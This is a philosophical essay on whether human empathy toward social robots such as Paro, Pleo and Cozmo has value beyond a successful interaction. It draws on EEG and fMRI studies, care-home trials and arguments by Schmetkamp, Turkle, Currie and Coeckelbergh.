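# Whether empathy toward social robots has value beyond a successful interaction

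## What empathy with a robot is, and what it could be good for

A social robot has a body and is designed to interact with people through social cues such as gaze, voice, movement or a show of emotion. People tend to respond to those cues much as they would to an animal's or a person's. In *Diary*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle (2006) describes a session she recorded in a nursing home outside Boston for a study of robots and the elderly. A woman whose son had broken off relations with her sat with Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal. She was sad, and she came to believe that the seal was sad too. She stroked it, told it that things were hard, and kept petting it to comfort it. Turkle adds that in doing so the woman was also trying to comfort herself.

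Suppose petting the robot seal made the woman feel better. Most people would call that good, and a nursing home might buy a seal for that reason alone. It is harder to say whether her empathy with the seal had any value beyond that, whether for her as a person, for whatever relation she had with the seal, or even for the seal itself. Turkle raised a version of this question when she asked whether such attachments might feel good and still be morally bad for people. Her listeners usually think first of the comfort pets give. At one talk, MIT News reported, she answered that she isn't sure what a dog can sense but is sure that Paro knows nothing.

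Many robots don't raise the question of empathy. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) describes a robot as a machine with a body, sensors that take in its surroundings and actuators that act on them to perform some task. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description, but its task is to clean floors, while the task of a social robot such as the robot seal Paro is to interact with people. Paro makes eye contact by working out where a voice comes from, detects whether a hand strokes it gently or roughly, and changes its behaviour accordingly. Social robots don't need a human shape, so robot seals and dogs count. Chatbots don't count because they have no body, although people attribute minds to them too.

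### Empathy, contagion and sympathy

Empathy means grasping or sharing another's state or perspective while keeping self and other apart. This separation distinguishes it from emotional contagion. Someone who starts to panic in a panicking crowd may not notice that her fear came from the people around her, but if she were empathising, she would recognise the fear as theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, if you feel sad on seeing a sad face, your sadness is empathic only if you are still attending to the other person and not reacting to something in your own life.

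Cognitive empathy is working out what another thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something similar oneself. You can infer from a stranger's tears that he is sad without feeling sad yourself or wanting him to feel better. Sympathy is concern for another's well-being, with some motive to help. It is also called compassion, though some writers reserve that word for serious misfortunes. Sympathy doesn't require a shared feeling, since a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough to prompt it. Psychologists also speak of personal distress, where another's trouble makes a person feel bad without making her concerned for them.

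In practice these responses occur together, as they did for the woman with the seal. She ascribed sadness to Paro, which is the cognitive form of empathy. She was sad herself, but about her son, and she was already sad before she saw any sadness in the seal, so this looks more like projection than sharing. She also tried to console the seal, which is sympathy. Whether any of this counts as empathy, when the robot may have no feelings to grasp, is a separate dispute. For now, "empathy with a robot" will refer to responses like these, whether or not the robot feels anything.

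Unlike sympathy, empathy need not involve kindness. The philosopher Susanne Schmetkamp (2020) points out in *Understanding A.I.* that a sadist also needs empathy to comprehend his victim's suffering, though he has no wish to relieve it. So even if kindness to robots is good for people, it doesn't follow that empathy with robots is too.

Experimenters often confuse empathy with sympathy. Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, gives the example of a 2009 study by Riek and colleagues, who set out to measure empathy with robots of differing human likeness. They showed people film clips and asked how sorry they felt for the protagonist, which is a question about sympathy. They expected people who scored higher on a standard empathy questionnaire to feel sorrier for the robots, but the scores did not predict this. Quick is not surprised, since most of the questionnaire concerns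 skill at reading other people. On Quick's account, sympathy involves judgements that this skill does not, namely that the trouble is serious, that the sufferer is not to blame for it (or has an excuse), and that the sufferer matters somehow to the sympathiser's own concerns. Reports that people "empathise" with robots should therefore be checked against the question the participants answered.

### Agents, patients and indirect protection

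A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Many beings are both, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* notes that the two classes don't coincide. A newborn, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. According to Nyholm and colleagues, Luciano Floridi accepts that robots can be agents but denies that they can be patients, whereas Carissa Véliz holds that machines without consciousness can be neither.

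A moral patient is an entity that has moral status, also called moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines having this status as counting morally for one's own sake, even if only a little. If a dog has moral status, there is a reason not to hurt it for the dog's own sake, even if hurting it would leave nobody else worse off.

People can have good reasons to protect a thing that lacks moral status. Kant denied that animals have moral status but still condemned cruelty to them, because he thought it makes a man hard toward people. A thing has indirect moral status when it is protected because of how its treatment affects people, and not for its own sake. The protection can also serve people other than those who might suffer from someone's hardened character. Vincent Müller, whose view Nyholm and colleagues report, thinks that a person who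 mistreats a robot may wrong its owner, but can no more wrong the robot than he can wrong a toaster. According to the book review *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots*, Nyholm holds that people have no direct duties to robots until robots develop an inner life like that of a human or an animal, and that until then people should restrain themselves out of respect for beings that do have moral status. If the nursing home told its staff not to hit Paro in front of the woman, it would be protecting the seal in this indirect way, for her sake.

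Empathy between people and robots seems to run in two directions. Quick argues that when a person sympathises with a robot, the robot figures as a possible moral patient. A robot that displays sympathy for a person appears as a possible moral agent. Both can occur in one household. In *Rise of AI and loneliness drives demand for robot pets*, Jenny Cai (2025) describes Haruka Uto, a 31-year-old in Tokyo who lives alone with two furry robots called Moflin. Uto says that they seem to be in a good mood when they hear her voice, and that they refresh her with hugs when she comes home tired. Her reading of their mood is an example of the empathy discussed here. The robots' simulated care for her is a separate subject with its own problems, and is discussed only where it explains why people respond as they do.

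### Valuable as a means, valuable for its own sake

A thing has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and final value if it is good for its own sake. A bus ticket has only instrumental value. A thing can have both kinds of value. Friendship is useful, and most people think it is also good for its own sake.

We can tell them apart by asking whether anything would be missing if the good result credited to empathy had come about without it. If not, the empathy was valuable as a means to that result, and any other means would have done. If something would be missing, the empathy either has value of its own or is part of what we value.

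The test is whether we would miss the empathy if there were another way to get the same result. A means may be irreplaceable in practice, because nobody knows another way to get the result, and still be only a means. The answer also depends on how we describe the result. Something other than empathy could make a resident calmer, but there is no substitute if the result is that "the resident has shown fellow feeling", because fellow feeling is already part of the description. An argument that starts from that description is circular.

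The value of empathy with a robot could lie in the outcome of the interaction, the empathiser's character, the relation between person and robot together with people's understanding of themselves, or the robot itself. Value beyond the outcome can still be instrumental.

CBS News, in *Robo-dogs and therapy bots*, reported on a kindergarten in Nagoya that keeps two Lovot robots, Rice Cake and Cocoa, instead of the traditional class guinea pig or bunny. The teachers said that the robots reduce anxiety and teach the children to be more humane. These are impressions, not measurements, but if the teachers are right, the benefit extends well beyond playing with the robots, since humane children will also be humane at home and in the playground. Under the test, it still counts as a further effect, because if a guinea pig made the children just as humane, nobody who cared only about humaneness would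 miss their empathy with the robots. "Valuable beyond the success of the interaction" and "not merely instrumental" are therefore different claims, and evidence of a lasting effect on character supports only the first.

Schmetkamp considers three arguments for why people should empathise with robots. The strategic argument is that empathy helps people anticipate what a robot will do and so interact with it successfully. The anti-barbarization argument, which she traces to Kant, is that being callous toward robots corrupts a person's character. The pragmatist argument, which is her own, is that people increasingly share a world with robots, and that taking them seriously as partners is part of how people understand themselves and their society.

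Schmetkamp calls the strategic value of empathy merely instrumental. Its value in the anti-barbarization argument also seems instrumental, at least in the Kantian form, since that argument recommends empathy for what it prevents. She claims that empathy has more than instrumental value in the pragmatist argument, and this claim will need the closest inspection. None of the three arguments depends on the robot itself having moral claims on us. Schmetkamp does write of taking robots seriously as partners "for their own sake", but she leaves their moral status outside the scope of her paper, so it is hard to say what the phrase commits her to.

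### The nursing home again

The scene with the seal shows how the candidates come apart. For the outcome, the test gives a quick answer. The woman wanted relief. Had her son telephoned, she might have had it without feeling anything for Paro, and as far as relief goes nothing would have been missing. (Turkle reports what the woman was trying to do and not whether it worked, so even this much value is a supposition.)

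The effect on her character is less clear. On a bad day she turned her attention to what looked like someone else's trouble, and a habit of doing so might make her gentler with the other residents. That gain would outlast the session and reach people who had never met Paro, but a cat might have done the same. A defender of empathy could reply that her gentleness with Paro was itself an instance of good character, not a cause of it, so nothing else could substitute for it. Robert Sparrow would disagree. According to Nyholm and colleagues, he holds that cruelty to a robot can reflect badly on a person but kindness to one cannot reflect well. Turkle has doubts about the habit too, because she thinks relationships with such machines fail to teach people what they need to know about empathy.

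If the relief and the gentler habits came about some other way, and the woman never felt anything for the seal, she would have no bond with Paro. The test would then show a loss, but only to someone who already values that bond for its own sake. Turkle does not think much of it. In her view, the woman believed that Paro understood her because the machine pushes certain "Darwinian" buttons, such as eye contact, and an exchange that depends on this is fundamentally deceitful. Self-understanding also involves more people than the one resident. Someone who consoles a machine as they would a friend takes some view, however vague, of what a companion is, and a society that gives its old people such companions takes a view of what it owes them. Turkle wonders whether plans of this sort make people less likely to look for other ways to provide care.

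If Paro understood nothing, then the woman consoled nobody and did Paro no good. Suppose instead that some later robot really can be sad. Consoling it would then help it, but the test would still apply. If a mechanical arm could relieve the robot's sadness just as well, the robot might be no worse off without a human who felt for it. Proof that a robot is a moral patient would show that people owe it decent treatment. Showing that they owe it empathy would take a further premise, for instance that the robot minds whether anyone understands it.

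## Pictures of a robot hand under a knife: is the response really empathy?

The woman who consoled the robot seal Paro was only one person, and she had her own reasons to be sad. Experiments can show whether a robot's apparent pain affects people more generally. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded the brain activity of 15 students as they looked at photographs of human and robot hands. Each photograph showed a knife either cutting a finger or a short distance away from the hand.

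The photographs covered seven everyday situations and showed each hand as its owner would see it. Each photograph appeared for half a second. Occasionally a question mark followed, and the student pressed a button to say whether the picture was painful, which kept their attention on pain. After the recording, the students rated how much pain the owner of each hand supposedly felt and how unpleasant they found the picture.

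Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures small voltage changes at the scalp. A single reading is too noisy to use, so researchers average about a hundred, each timed from the moment a picture appears. The average forms a wave with several peaks. In earlier studies, a broad peak called the P3 was larger when people saw someone in a painful situation, and it shrank when they weren't attending to the pain. Suzuki and colleagues therefore take the P3 to reflect a slower, controlled stage of empathy rather than an automatic reaction. They measured its rising half (350 to 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared) separately from its falling half (500 to 650 milliseconds).

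In the falling half, painful pictures produced a larger wave than harmless ones whether the hand was human or robotic. In the rising half, the difference between painful and harmless pictures was statistically significant for human hands (p = 0.018) but not for robot hands (p = 0.38). The researchers conclude that people empathise with humanoid robots, but that this empathy starts more weakly than it does for humans, perhaps because it is harder to take a robot's perspective.

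The evidence for that weaker start is thin. Finding a significant effect for human hands but not for robot hands doesn't show that the two effects differ. That requires a direct comparison, which here fell short of the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.079), as the researchers themselves warn. In the falling half, they found no significant difference between human and robot hands (p = 0.18), but a study of 15 people could easily miss one.

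In direct comparisons, the clearest difference between the hands came between 300 and 350 milliseconds, when the robot hand under the knife produced a larger response than the human hand under the knife. But activity at around that time also varies with how unnatural a picture looks, and a knife cutting a robot's hand looks odd. This difference may therefore have little to do with empathy.

Suzuki and colleagues also point out that their robot hand had the same basic shape as a human one, and suggest repeating the experiment with a fingerless hand. The students' ratings differed more between human and robot hands than the falling half of the P3 did. The knife raised their ratings of pain and of their own discomfort for both kinds of hand, but more for the human ones. Their scores on two empathy questionnaires did not correlate with the size of the brain effects.

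### A mistreated dinosaur and five days with Cozmo

A photograph of a hand leaves out most of what makes a robot social. *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2012) used Pleo, an entertainment robot shaped like a baby dinosaur. Participants watched one video of someone treating Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, 40 volunteers took part, and the robot purred and babbled when shown affection but made crying and choking noises when abused.

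The torture video raised participants' physiological arousal. They reported more negative and fewer positive feelings after it, and they expressed concern for the robot, which is a form of sympathy. Participants who had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand reacted no differently from those who had never seen it.

The same group then put 14 volunteers in a brain scanner. IEEE Spectrum's *Brain Scans Show Humans Feel for Robots* reports that the volunteers watched clips of a woman in a green T-shirt, a small green dinosaur robot and a green box. Rosenthal-von der Putten, Schulte and colleagues report in *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots* that each was treated either affectionately or violently. The box is a useful control because viewers might dislike rough handling of any object.

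Later writers emphasise different parts of the result. The 2023 review *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* stresses that the amygdala, the insula and the inferior frontal gyrus showed similar activity for the human and the robot. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot*, stress that the right putamen, a region involved in processing emotion, responded more strongly to violence against the person. Both can be true if people respond to a robot much as they do to a person, but less strongly.

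Cross and colleagues suspected that lack of practice explains part of this gap, because people spend their whole lives with other people and almost no time with robots. They scanned 26 people, sent each home for five days with a palm-sized robot called Cozmo, and scanned them again. In the scanner, participants watched an actress and Cozmo apparently receiving painful or pleasant electric stimulation. To show pain, Cozmo rolled backwards, tilted its illuminated eyes downwards and raised its fork-lift arms.

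The design relied on the fact that a brain region usually responds less to something if it has just responded to something similar. If seeing Cozmo in pain draws on the same processes as seeing a person in pain, the response to Cozmo should be weaker just after a video of the actress in pain. The researchers predicted that this drop would be larger once people had got to know the robot.

The week with Cozmo didn't have that effect. Participants spent a little over three hours with the robot on average, and leaving out the six who spent less than two hours made no difference. On a scale where five was the most intense pain or pleasure, participants gave the actress a median of 3.9 and the robot 2.6, and the week with Cozmo did not raise their ratings of the robot. They also rated how much they felt the robot overlapped with themselves, and the median was 3 out of 7 both before and after the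 week.

Neither ten minutes with Pleo nor five days with Cozmo changed the response. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people respond less to robots just because robots are unfamiliar, since three hours with a robot is very little compared with a lifetime around people. People may also have given lower ratings because they were less sure what Cozmo's raised fork-lift arm meant than what a wince meant. In pilot tests, viewers disagreed more about Cozmo's expressions than about the actress's.

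*Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (Chin, Haring and colleagues, 2026) used faces instead of hands. The researchers edited a needle piercing the face into photographs of ten people and ten robots. While 39 students rated how much pain each face was feeling, the researchers used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The students rated human faces as feeling more pain than robot faces, but the needle raised the ratings by about the same amount for both. With the hands, the knife had raised pain ratings more for humans than for robots.

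Chin and colleagues found no difference in prefrontal activity between human and robot faces. But they also found no difference between faces with a needle and faces without one, even when the faces were human. Because their measure did not pick up the response to human pain, we can't use it to determine whether the response to robot pain is the same.

### What the recordings can show

These experiments show that many people react to a robot's apparent pain, though they usually report a weaker reaction than to a person's. It is harder to tell from a recording whether the reaction is empathy. Arousal rises with many emotions, including fear and anger. A larger P3 shows that the students distinguished painful pictures from harmless ones while attending to pain, but they might have done so just by noticing that a knife was damaging a hand. Empathy would also require grasping or sharing someone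 else's state.

In the needle study, Chin and colleagues gave the students a questionnaire that measures four tendencies: taking other people's points of view, feeling concern for them, getting absorbed in the lives of fictional characters, and feeling personal distress. Only personal distress was related to brain activity. Students who scored higher on it showed more activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex in response to the needle, on both human and robot faces. Because personal distress is about oneself, part of what people feel at the sight of a robot in pain may be their own discomfort with needles and knives. The finding is weak evidence, since it comes from one of twenty measuring points in a small sample.

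The response to the robot could be empathy even though the robot wasn't in pain. The humans in two of these experiments weren't in pain either. The actress in the Cozmo experiment received no electric stimulation, and the people in the needle photographs had neutral faces and an edited needle. If the absence of real pain disqualifies the response to the robot, it also disqualifies the response to the actress and much of what psychologists know about empathy from posed pictures.

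One could reply that the actress can at least feel pain. A viewer who infers from her wince that she is in pain is wrong this time, but that inference is usually right. If robots feel nothing, nobody has ever been right to ascribe pain to one. This distinction seems fair to me, but it concerns the robot rather than the viewer's response, so more brain scans would not settle it.

This dispute remains unsettled. Cameron and colleagues (2026) review the experiments, ethics and engineering in *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, and one of their opening questions is still whether empathy for robots makes sense for humans. They count compassion as part of empathy, so their question is broader than the one about brain waves. The 2023 review *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* describes early findings from studies outside the laboratory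 as mixed.

### What is there to empathise with?

Schmetkamp describes a philosophical puzzle. Empathy is directed at another's mental states, so if robots have no consciousness, and therefore no emotions or experiences, there seems to be nothing to empathize with.

How serious this problem is depends on how empathy works, which philosophers dispute. Some think we infer what others feel from general rules, such as that people who wince are usually in pain. Others think we imagine ourselves in another person's situation and project the result onto them. We can do either with a robot, even if the conclusion we reach is false. A third group thinks we see another person's experience directly in their face and movements. This view has the most trouble with robots, because a robot has no experience to see.

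The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn suggested a solution in *Empathy with Inanimate Objects and the Uncanny Valley* (2009), which Schmetkamp quotes. In her account, when we see an inanimate object do something expressive, we imagine seeing a human being do it. Someone who watches Pleo cry imagines seeing a person cry. They don't have to believe that Pleo is unhappy, just as someone who sees a face in a cloud doesn't have to believe that the cloud has a face.

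This would explain why people react to a robot hand although they know that it feels nothing. It also fits the hand's human shape, and the fingerless hand that Suzuki and colleagues propose would be a good test of it. If the response depends on imagining a human hand, it should weaken as the robot hand looks less human. The response to Pleo is harder to explain this way because Pleo purrs, so the account probably has to allow that we sometimes imagine perceiving an animal.

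It is harder to say whom the empathy is for. If the viewer imagines perceiving a person in pain, then arguably she empathises with that imagined person, and the robot only prompts her. Misselhorn's account explains the response well, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the robot itself.

### Robots and fictional characters

Schmetkamp compares robots with characters in novels and films. Neither has real emotions or beliefs, but both express them, and people respond by ascribing a mind to them. She thinks we mainly grasp a character's perspective, meaning how the world looks to the character and what matters to her in it. A reader can follow Anna Karenina's view of her marriage without believing that she exists. Similarly, someone who works with a robot can imagine how it perceives the room and what it is trying to do.

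Schmetkamp acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Characters don't interact with their readers and can't reject what readers attribute to them, whereas a robot is present and can object. Her example is a robot that must make sure an unwilling patient takes his medicine.

The example doesn't quite support the point about a veto. The robot opposes what the patient wants to do, but it doesn't correct his idea of what it feels. Cozmo would be a better example. As Cross and colleagues explain, its software keeps a running value for frustration, which affects how strongly it reacts when it loses a game. Someone who thinks that Cozmo is frustrated could look up the value and discover that she is wrong. A number in a program is not a feeling, but it gives cognitive empathy something to be right or wrong about. (Getting it right may not be easy. Nearly 89 per cent of Cozmo's behaviour during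 the study gave mixed emotional signals.)

Fictional characters have richer perspectives than robots. Readers of a novel can learn what a character remembers, hopes for and regrets, and no robot has a story of that kind. Schmetkamp replies that a character's experiences are limited to what the narrator supplies and the reader makes of it, whereas a robot actually perceives its surroundings, evaluates them and acts on the result. She concludes that a robot has a perspective in a modest sense.

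This reply weakens the comparison with fiction that it is meant to defend. The comparison was supposed to show that we can empathise where there is no real mind. If a robot qualifies because it really perceives and evaluates things, the comparison adds little to the argument, and the question is whether such perceiving and evaluating are enough. The reply also doesn't apply to the robot hand in the photograph, which neither perceives nor interacts. Schmetkamp restricts her argument to robots with a face and a body that take part in everyday life.

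The experiments offer a little evidence on this comparison. To find the brain regions that respond to pain in each participant, Cross and colleagues played *Partly Cloudy*, an animated Pixar film in which an alligator bites the main character. They evidently assumed that a cartoon would be enough to activate those regions. On the other hand, if people respond to robots as they do to characters, we might expect those who easily lose themselves in stories to respond more. They didn't in the study by Chin and colleagues, but this was a weak test because the needles had no overall effect on brain activity.

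### Currie's denial

Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that we cannot empathise with some machines. Empathising with someone means taking up her point of view, which includes her beliefs, values and interests. ChatGPT has no emotions and no beliefs or desires of the usual kind. It doesn't care about anything and has no needs that anyone could meet. The user therefore has no point of view to take up, even if the exchange feels like empathy.

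Currie checks our dealings with ChatGPT against three standard accounts of empathy, one based on emotions, one on the other's subjective values, and one on cognitive states such as beliefs. These dealings don't count as empathy under any of the three. One could revise the accounts to include them, but Currie thinks it better scientific practice to keep the accounts and conclude that people are doing something else with ChatGPT.

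ChatGPT has no body, so it isn't a social robot, but Currie's subtitle extends the claim to any agent that lacks epistemic states, values or interests. A body might help a robot have epistemic states. Cozmo recognises faces and reacts to the edge of a table, and Schmetkamp would say such a robot knows something about its surroundings. Whether that amounts to belief depends on one's theory of belief. Daniel Dennett, whom she cites, thinks we can treat something as having beliefs and desires to predict what it will do, and this often works with robots.

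A body does less to give a robot values and interests. Cozmo needs charging only in the way a torch does. A flat battery is a nuisance for the person who wanted to play, but it isn't obviously bad for Cozmo. Currie's argument therefore applies fairly well to current robots on the accounts based on emotions and values, and less securely on the cognitive one. It applies fully to a robot hand in a photograph.

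Fictional characters are a harder case for Currie, who lists them with humans and animals as having ordinary beliefs and desires. Anna Karenina doesn't exist, so she has beliefs only according to the novel. If that is enough for empathy, a robot could also qualify, because its makers can give it a story. For example, before participants in the study by Cross and colleagues met Cozmo, they watched a video that introduced it as a "robot with personality". If having beliefs only in a story isn't enough, Currie's argument also rules out empathy with Anna Karenina, which many people will find harder to accept than the conclusion about ChatGPT.

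A long novel settles far more about its heroine than a short video settles about Cozmo, and Currie could say so in reply. But this is a difference of degree, and someone could write Cozmo a longer story. Currie could more promisingly separate the character from the machine. Children at a puppet show feel for the character, and nobody thinks they are empathising with wood and string. People who feel for Cozmo may likewise be empathising with a character that the machine portrays. Currie could then accept empathy with fictional characters while denying it for the device, and the empathy would be no evidence of what we owe the device.

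### If the response is a misfire

If the reaction to the robot hand is a misfire, a response suited to living bodies has been triggered by something that merely resembles one. According to *When a feature becomes a bug*, a paper on evolutionary mismatch in human–robot interaction, more empathic people may feel more discomfort when they face a decision that could harm a humanlike robot. If this is a misfire, their discomfort is like the fear people feel on a glass floor high above the street. The fear is real and comes from a capacity worth having, but it doesn't protect anyone because there is no danger of falling.

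The value of such empathy would have to lie in its effects or in the people who have it, and Misselhorn looks for it there in her own moral argument about robots. Neither kind of value depends on the robot feeling anything.

The conclusion is much the same if people are imagining the robot's pain rather than mistaking it for real. A reader who weeps for Anna Karenina knows Anna isn't real, and weeping may be good for the reader, but it does nothing for Anna. The same is true of empathy for a robot that feels nothing. Suzuki and colleagues recorded the students' brain waves, which would presumably have looked the same if the pictured hand could have felt the knife.

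## A companion robot in a care home: empathy as a means

Empathy for a robot might do people good even if the robot has no feelings to share. Care homes are a good place to look for such benefits because researchers have run controlled trials there with Paro, the robot seal that the woman in the nursing home tried to console.

Paro weighs 2.55 kilograms, about as much as a small newborn. It can't crawl, so someone has to pick it up or bring it to the table. When a person talks to it or strokes it, it moves its flippers, tilts its head, blinks and makes sounds like a seal pup's. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) write in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* that it also learns the name its users give it and gradually makes more affectionate gestures toward them. Its designers modeled it on therapy with live animals, which doesn't suit every home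 because some residents fear animals and the animals need care.

### A working seal and a switched-off seal

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, tested whether Paro helps people with dementia. They recruited 415 residents aged 60 or over from 28 care homes in South-East Queensland, Australia. More than half lived in secure dementia units. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes rather than individual residents, because residents in the comparison groups might otherwise have come across the robot in the lounge. Residents in nine homes received the working seal, those in ten received the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and those in the other nine received only their usual care.

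Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave the resident the robot seal with a short scripted introduction, left them to do what they liked with it, and came back 15 minutes later. In earlier studies, someone had stayed to encourage the resident, which made it hard to tell whether the seal or the human company caused any improvement.

The assistants filmed each resident at intervals, and trained coders timed how long the resident looked at the seal, talked to it, or showed emotions such as pleasure and anger. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire about each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks. The table gives the main results after ten weeks as Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages divided by the spread among individuals. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

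| Outcome | Working seal against switched-off seal | Working seal against usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking at the seal | more (0.61) | no seal to look at |
| Talking to the seal | more (0.29) | no seal to talk to |
| Pleasure | no significant difference | more (0.20) |
| Agitation, on video | no significant difference | less (0.12) |
| Agitation, rated by staff | no significant difference | no significant difference |

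The working seal held the residents' attention better than the switched-off one, but after ten weeks it had no clear advantage in mood or agitation. The trial may have missed a small advantage, and many staff left the agitation questionnaire incomplete. In the first week the working seal gave residents more pleasure, with a medium effect of 0.59, but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant, so novelty probably explains much of it. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found little sign of lasting benefit.

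Some residents also became angrier in the early weeks. In the videos, they got angry when the seal interrupted what they were doing, when other residents kept handling it, or when an assistant took it away, but their anger wasn't directed at the seal.

Moyle and colleagues conclude that a home with little money may do well enough with a soft toy. They add that homes should not use Paro to replace staff time.

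Residents could also have felt for the switched-off seal, since it had the same baby's face and the same weight in the lap, and people feel for dolls. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of empathy. The researchers also measured looking, talking and mood, none of which is empathy. A resident may stare at a moving flipper out of curiosity, for example. To find out whether empathy produced the comfort, researchers would have to check whether the residents who felt for the seal gained more than those who merely enjoyed it.

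Live animals are another useful comparison, since a pet might give the same comfort. The review *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists a small 2013 study from New Zealand in which residents touched and talked to Paro more than they did the home's dog, which is again evidence about attention.

### A newer trial in Japanese group homes

Inoue and colleagues studied what happens when Paro is available and staff do almost nothing. In six group homes in Tokyo and Hyogo, staff put the seal on a table in the common room for an hour, announced that it was there, and invited the residents to play with it. Half of the homes were to do this once a week for a month, and the other half three times a week. The published analysis covers 85 residents.

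Staff filled in a questionnaire on each resident's symptoms, such as anxiety and irritability, and on how much these symptoms burdened the carers. The burden score fell by about 3.3 points more in the homes with three sessions a week (p = 0.030). The difference between the two groups in symptom severity was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

The result is fragile. The researchers had aimed for 147 participants but stopped early in March 2020 because of Covid-19. They included no group without a robot, so the trial can only compare more exposure to Paro with less. Care workers rated the burden, and they almost certainly noticed how often the seal was present. One co-author, Takanori Shibata, works at the Japanese institute that developed Paro.

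If the finding holds up, the carers benefited most clearly. A resident's fondness for the robot seal would then be useful to carers who may feel nothing for the robot themselves and would be just as pleased if a radio had the same effect.

### The strategic argument

Suppose a care home also has a robot that fetches and carries. A resident who can tell that it is trying to hand her a glass will reach out at the right moment, which makes a spill less likely. The strategic argument fits this sort of case best. People who understand what a robot is trying to do can predict it and cooperate with it, so anyone who wants the interaction to succeed has a reason to empathise.

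Schmetkamp describes the "should" in this argument as a hypothetical imperative, Kant's term for advice that applies only to people who have the goal it serves. "You should book early" doesn't apply to someone who isn't travelling, and a resident who doesn't want the glass has no strategic reason to take the robot's perspective. The goal doesn't have to be good, either. A burglar who wants to get past a security robot has a strategic reason to take its perspective. Schmetkamp therefore does not regard the argument as directly moral.

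This reason for empathy also no longer holds if something else works better. A light on the robot's arm showing where it was about to move would help the resident take the glass without thinking about what the robot was trying to do. The empathy that helps here is mostly cognitive anyway. To cooperate with the robot, she needs to know what it will do next, and feeling something on its behalf might only distract her.

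This version of the argument doesn't fit Paro well. There is little to predict about a seal that wriggles when someone strokes it, and little goes wrong if the prediction fails. A session with Paro succeeds if it leaves the resident calmer or happier. The argument for Paro would have to be that empathy makes people respond to the seal in a way that comforts them, so anyone who wants the comfort has a reason to want the empathy.

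But the staff usually have that reason, rather than the resident. They want her to be calmer and can encourage her to respond to the seal. She doesn't console it to lower her own agitation score, and if she tried, it might not work, because she would be attending to herself. The strategic "should" is therefore advice to staff about what to encourage in her, and her empathy becomes one of the things they manage. This isn't necessarily sinister, since staff also play music to cheer people up, but the resident may see the encounter quite differently from the people who arranged it.

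Schmetkamp writes that, on the strategic argument, the robot is more a tool than a collaborator, and is neither a moral agent nor a moral patient. More exactly, the argument doesn't change the robot's moral status. A nurse may read a patient's mood to get him to take a pill, and he is still a moral patient even though her reason for empathising is strategic. Someone could likewise empathise strategically with a robot that had real feelings. But the argument can't give a robot a moral status it doesn't have on other grounds. Predicting a chess program's moves by asking what it is trying to do doesn't make the program responsible for them or make losing bad for it.

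### What a robot needs in order to be a companion

Paro's promoters offer it as a companion, according to a teaching page from Lancaster University, and a companion is more than a tool. In *Artificial companions*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2010) asks under what conditions a robot could be one. He argues that this depends partly on whether people can feel empathy for the robot, which they can do only if it mirrors human vulnerabilities.

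Coeckelbergh distinguishes empathy-as-cognition from empathy-as-feeling, which roughly correspond to the cognitive and affective empathy discussed so far. He connects empathy-as-feeling to the moral sentiment tradition and its idea of "fellow feeling". The tradition's best-known members, the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith, traced moral judgement to people's capacity to be moved by one another's joys and sufferings. Smith thought we share others' feelings largely by imagining ourselves in their place. He noticed that we feel even for the dead, by imagining ourselves in the grave, so on his account fellow feeling doesn't always require the other to feel anything.

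The requirement of vulnerability is more plausible for the feeling part of empathy than for the cognitive part. The resident can work out that the robot that fetches things is heading for the kitchen without thinking it could be hurt. It is much harder to feel for something that seems impossible to harm. Even shared joy seems to need some vulnerability, since people are glad when a friend passes an exam partly because she could have failed.

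Paro shows how a machine might meet the condition. It weighs about as much as an infant, cries like a young animal, and stays where someone puts it. To a resident who depends on other people to wash and dress her, Paro may seem more helpless than she is. This may be part of its appeal, but neither trial tested the idea. Moyle and colleagues couldn't have tested it by comparing a working seal with a switched-off one, because both looked equally helpless.

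Paro can break, but a breakdown is no more clearly bad for Paro than a flat battery is for Cozmo. If companionship required a vulnerability that both sides really share, Paro would not qualify. Coeckelbergh requires only that the robot mirror human vulnerability, which it can do convincingly without being vulnerable itself. This makes the condition easier to meet, but it also invites the charge of deception.

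Coeckelbergh claims that a robot can be a companion only if it can receive empathy. It doesn't follow that every robot that receives empathy is a companion, still less that it is a moral patient. A child may feel sorry for a teddy bear with a torn ear, which makes the bear a recipient of empathy in the relevant sense, but nobody has wronged the bear by tearing it. (*Why Care About Robots?* (2018) sets out Coeckelbergh's relational account of moral standing, which is a separate and more ambitious claim.) The claim about companionship also doesn't imply that the robot is a moral agent, since a companion in this sense might, like a goldfish, not be responsible for its behaviour.

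However, the condition changes the role of empathy. Strategic empathy has substitutes, such as the light on the robot's arm. But if Coeckelbergh is right, nothing could replace the robot's capacity to receive empathy, because without it the robot would not be a companion. This matters to any resident who wants a companion, though a home that only wants calmer residents can ignore it and buy soft toys.

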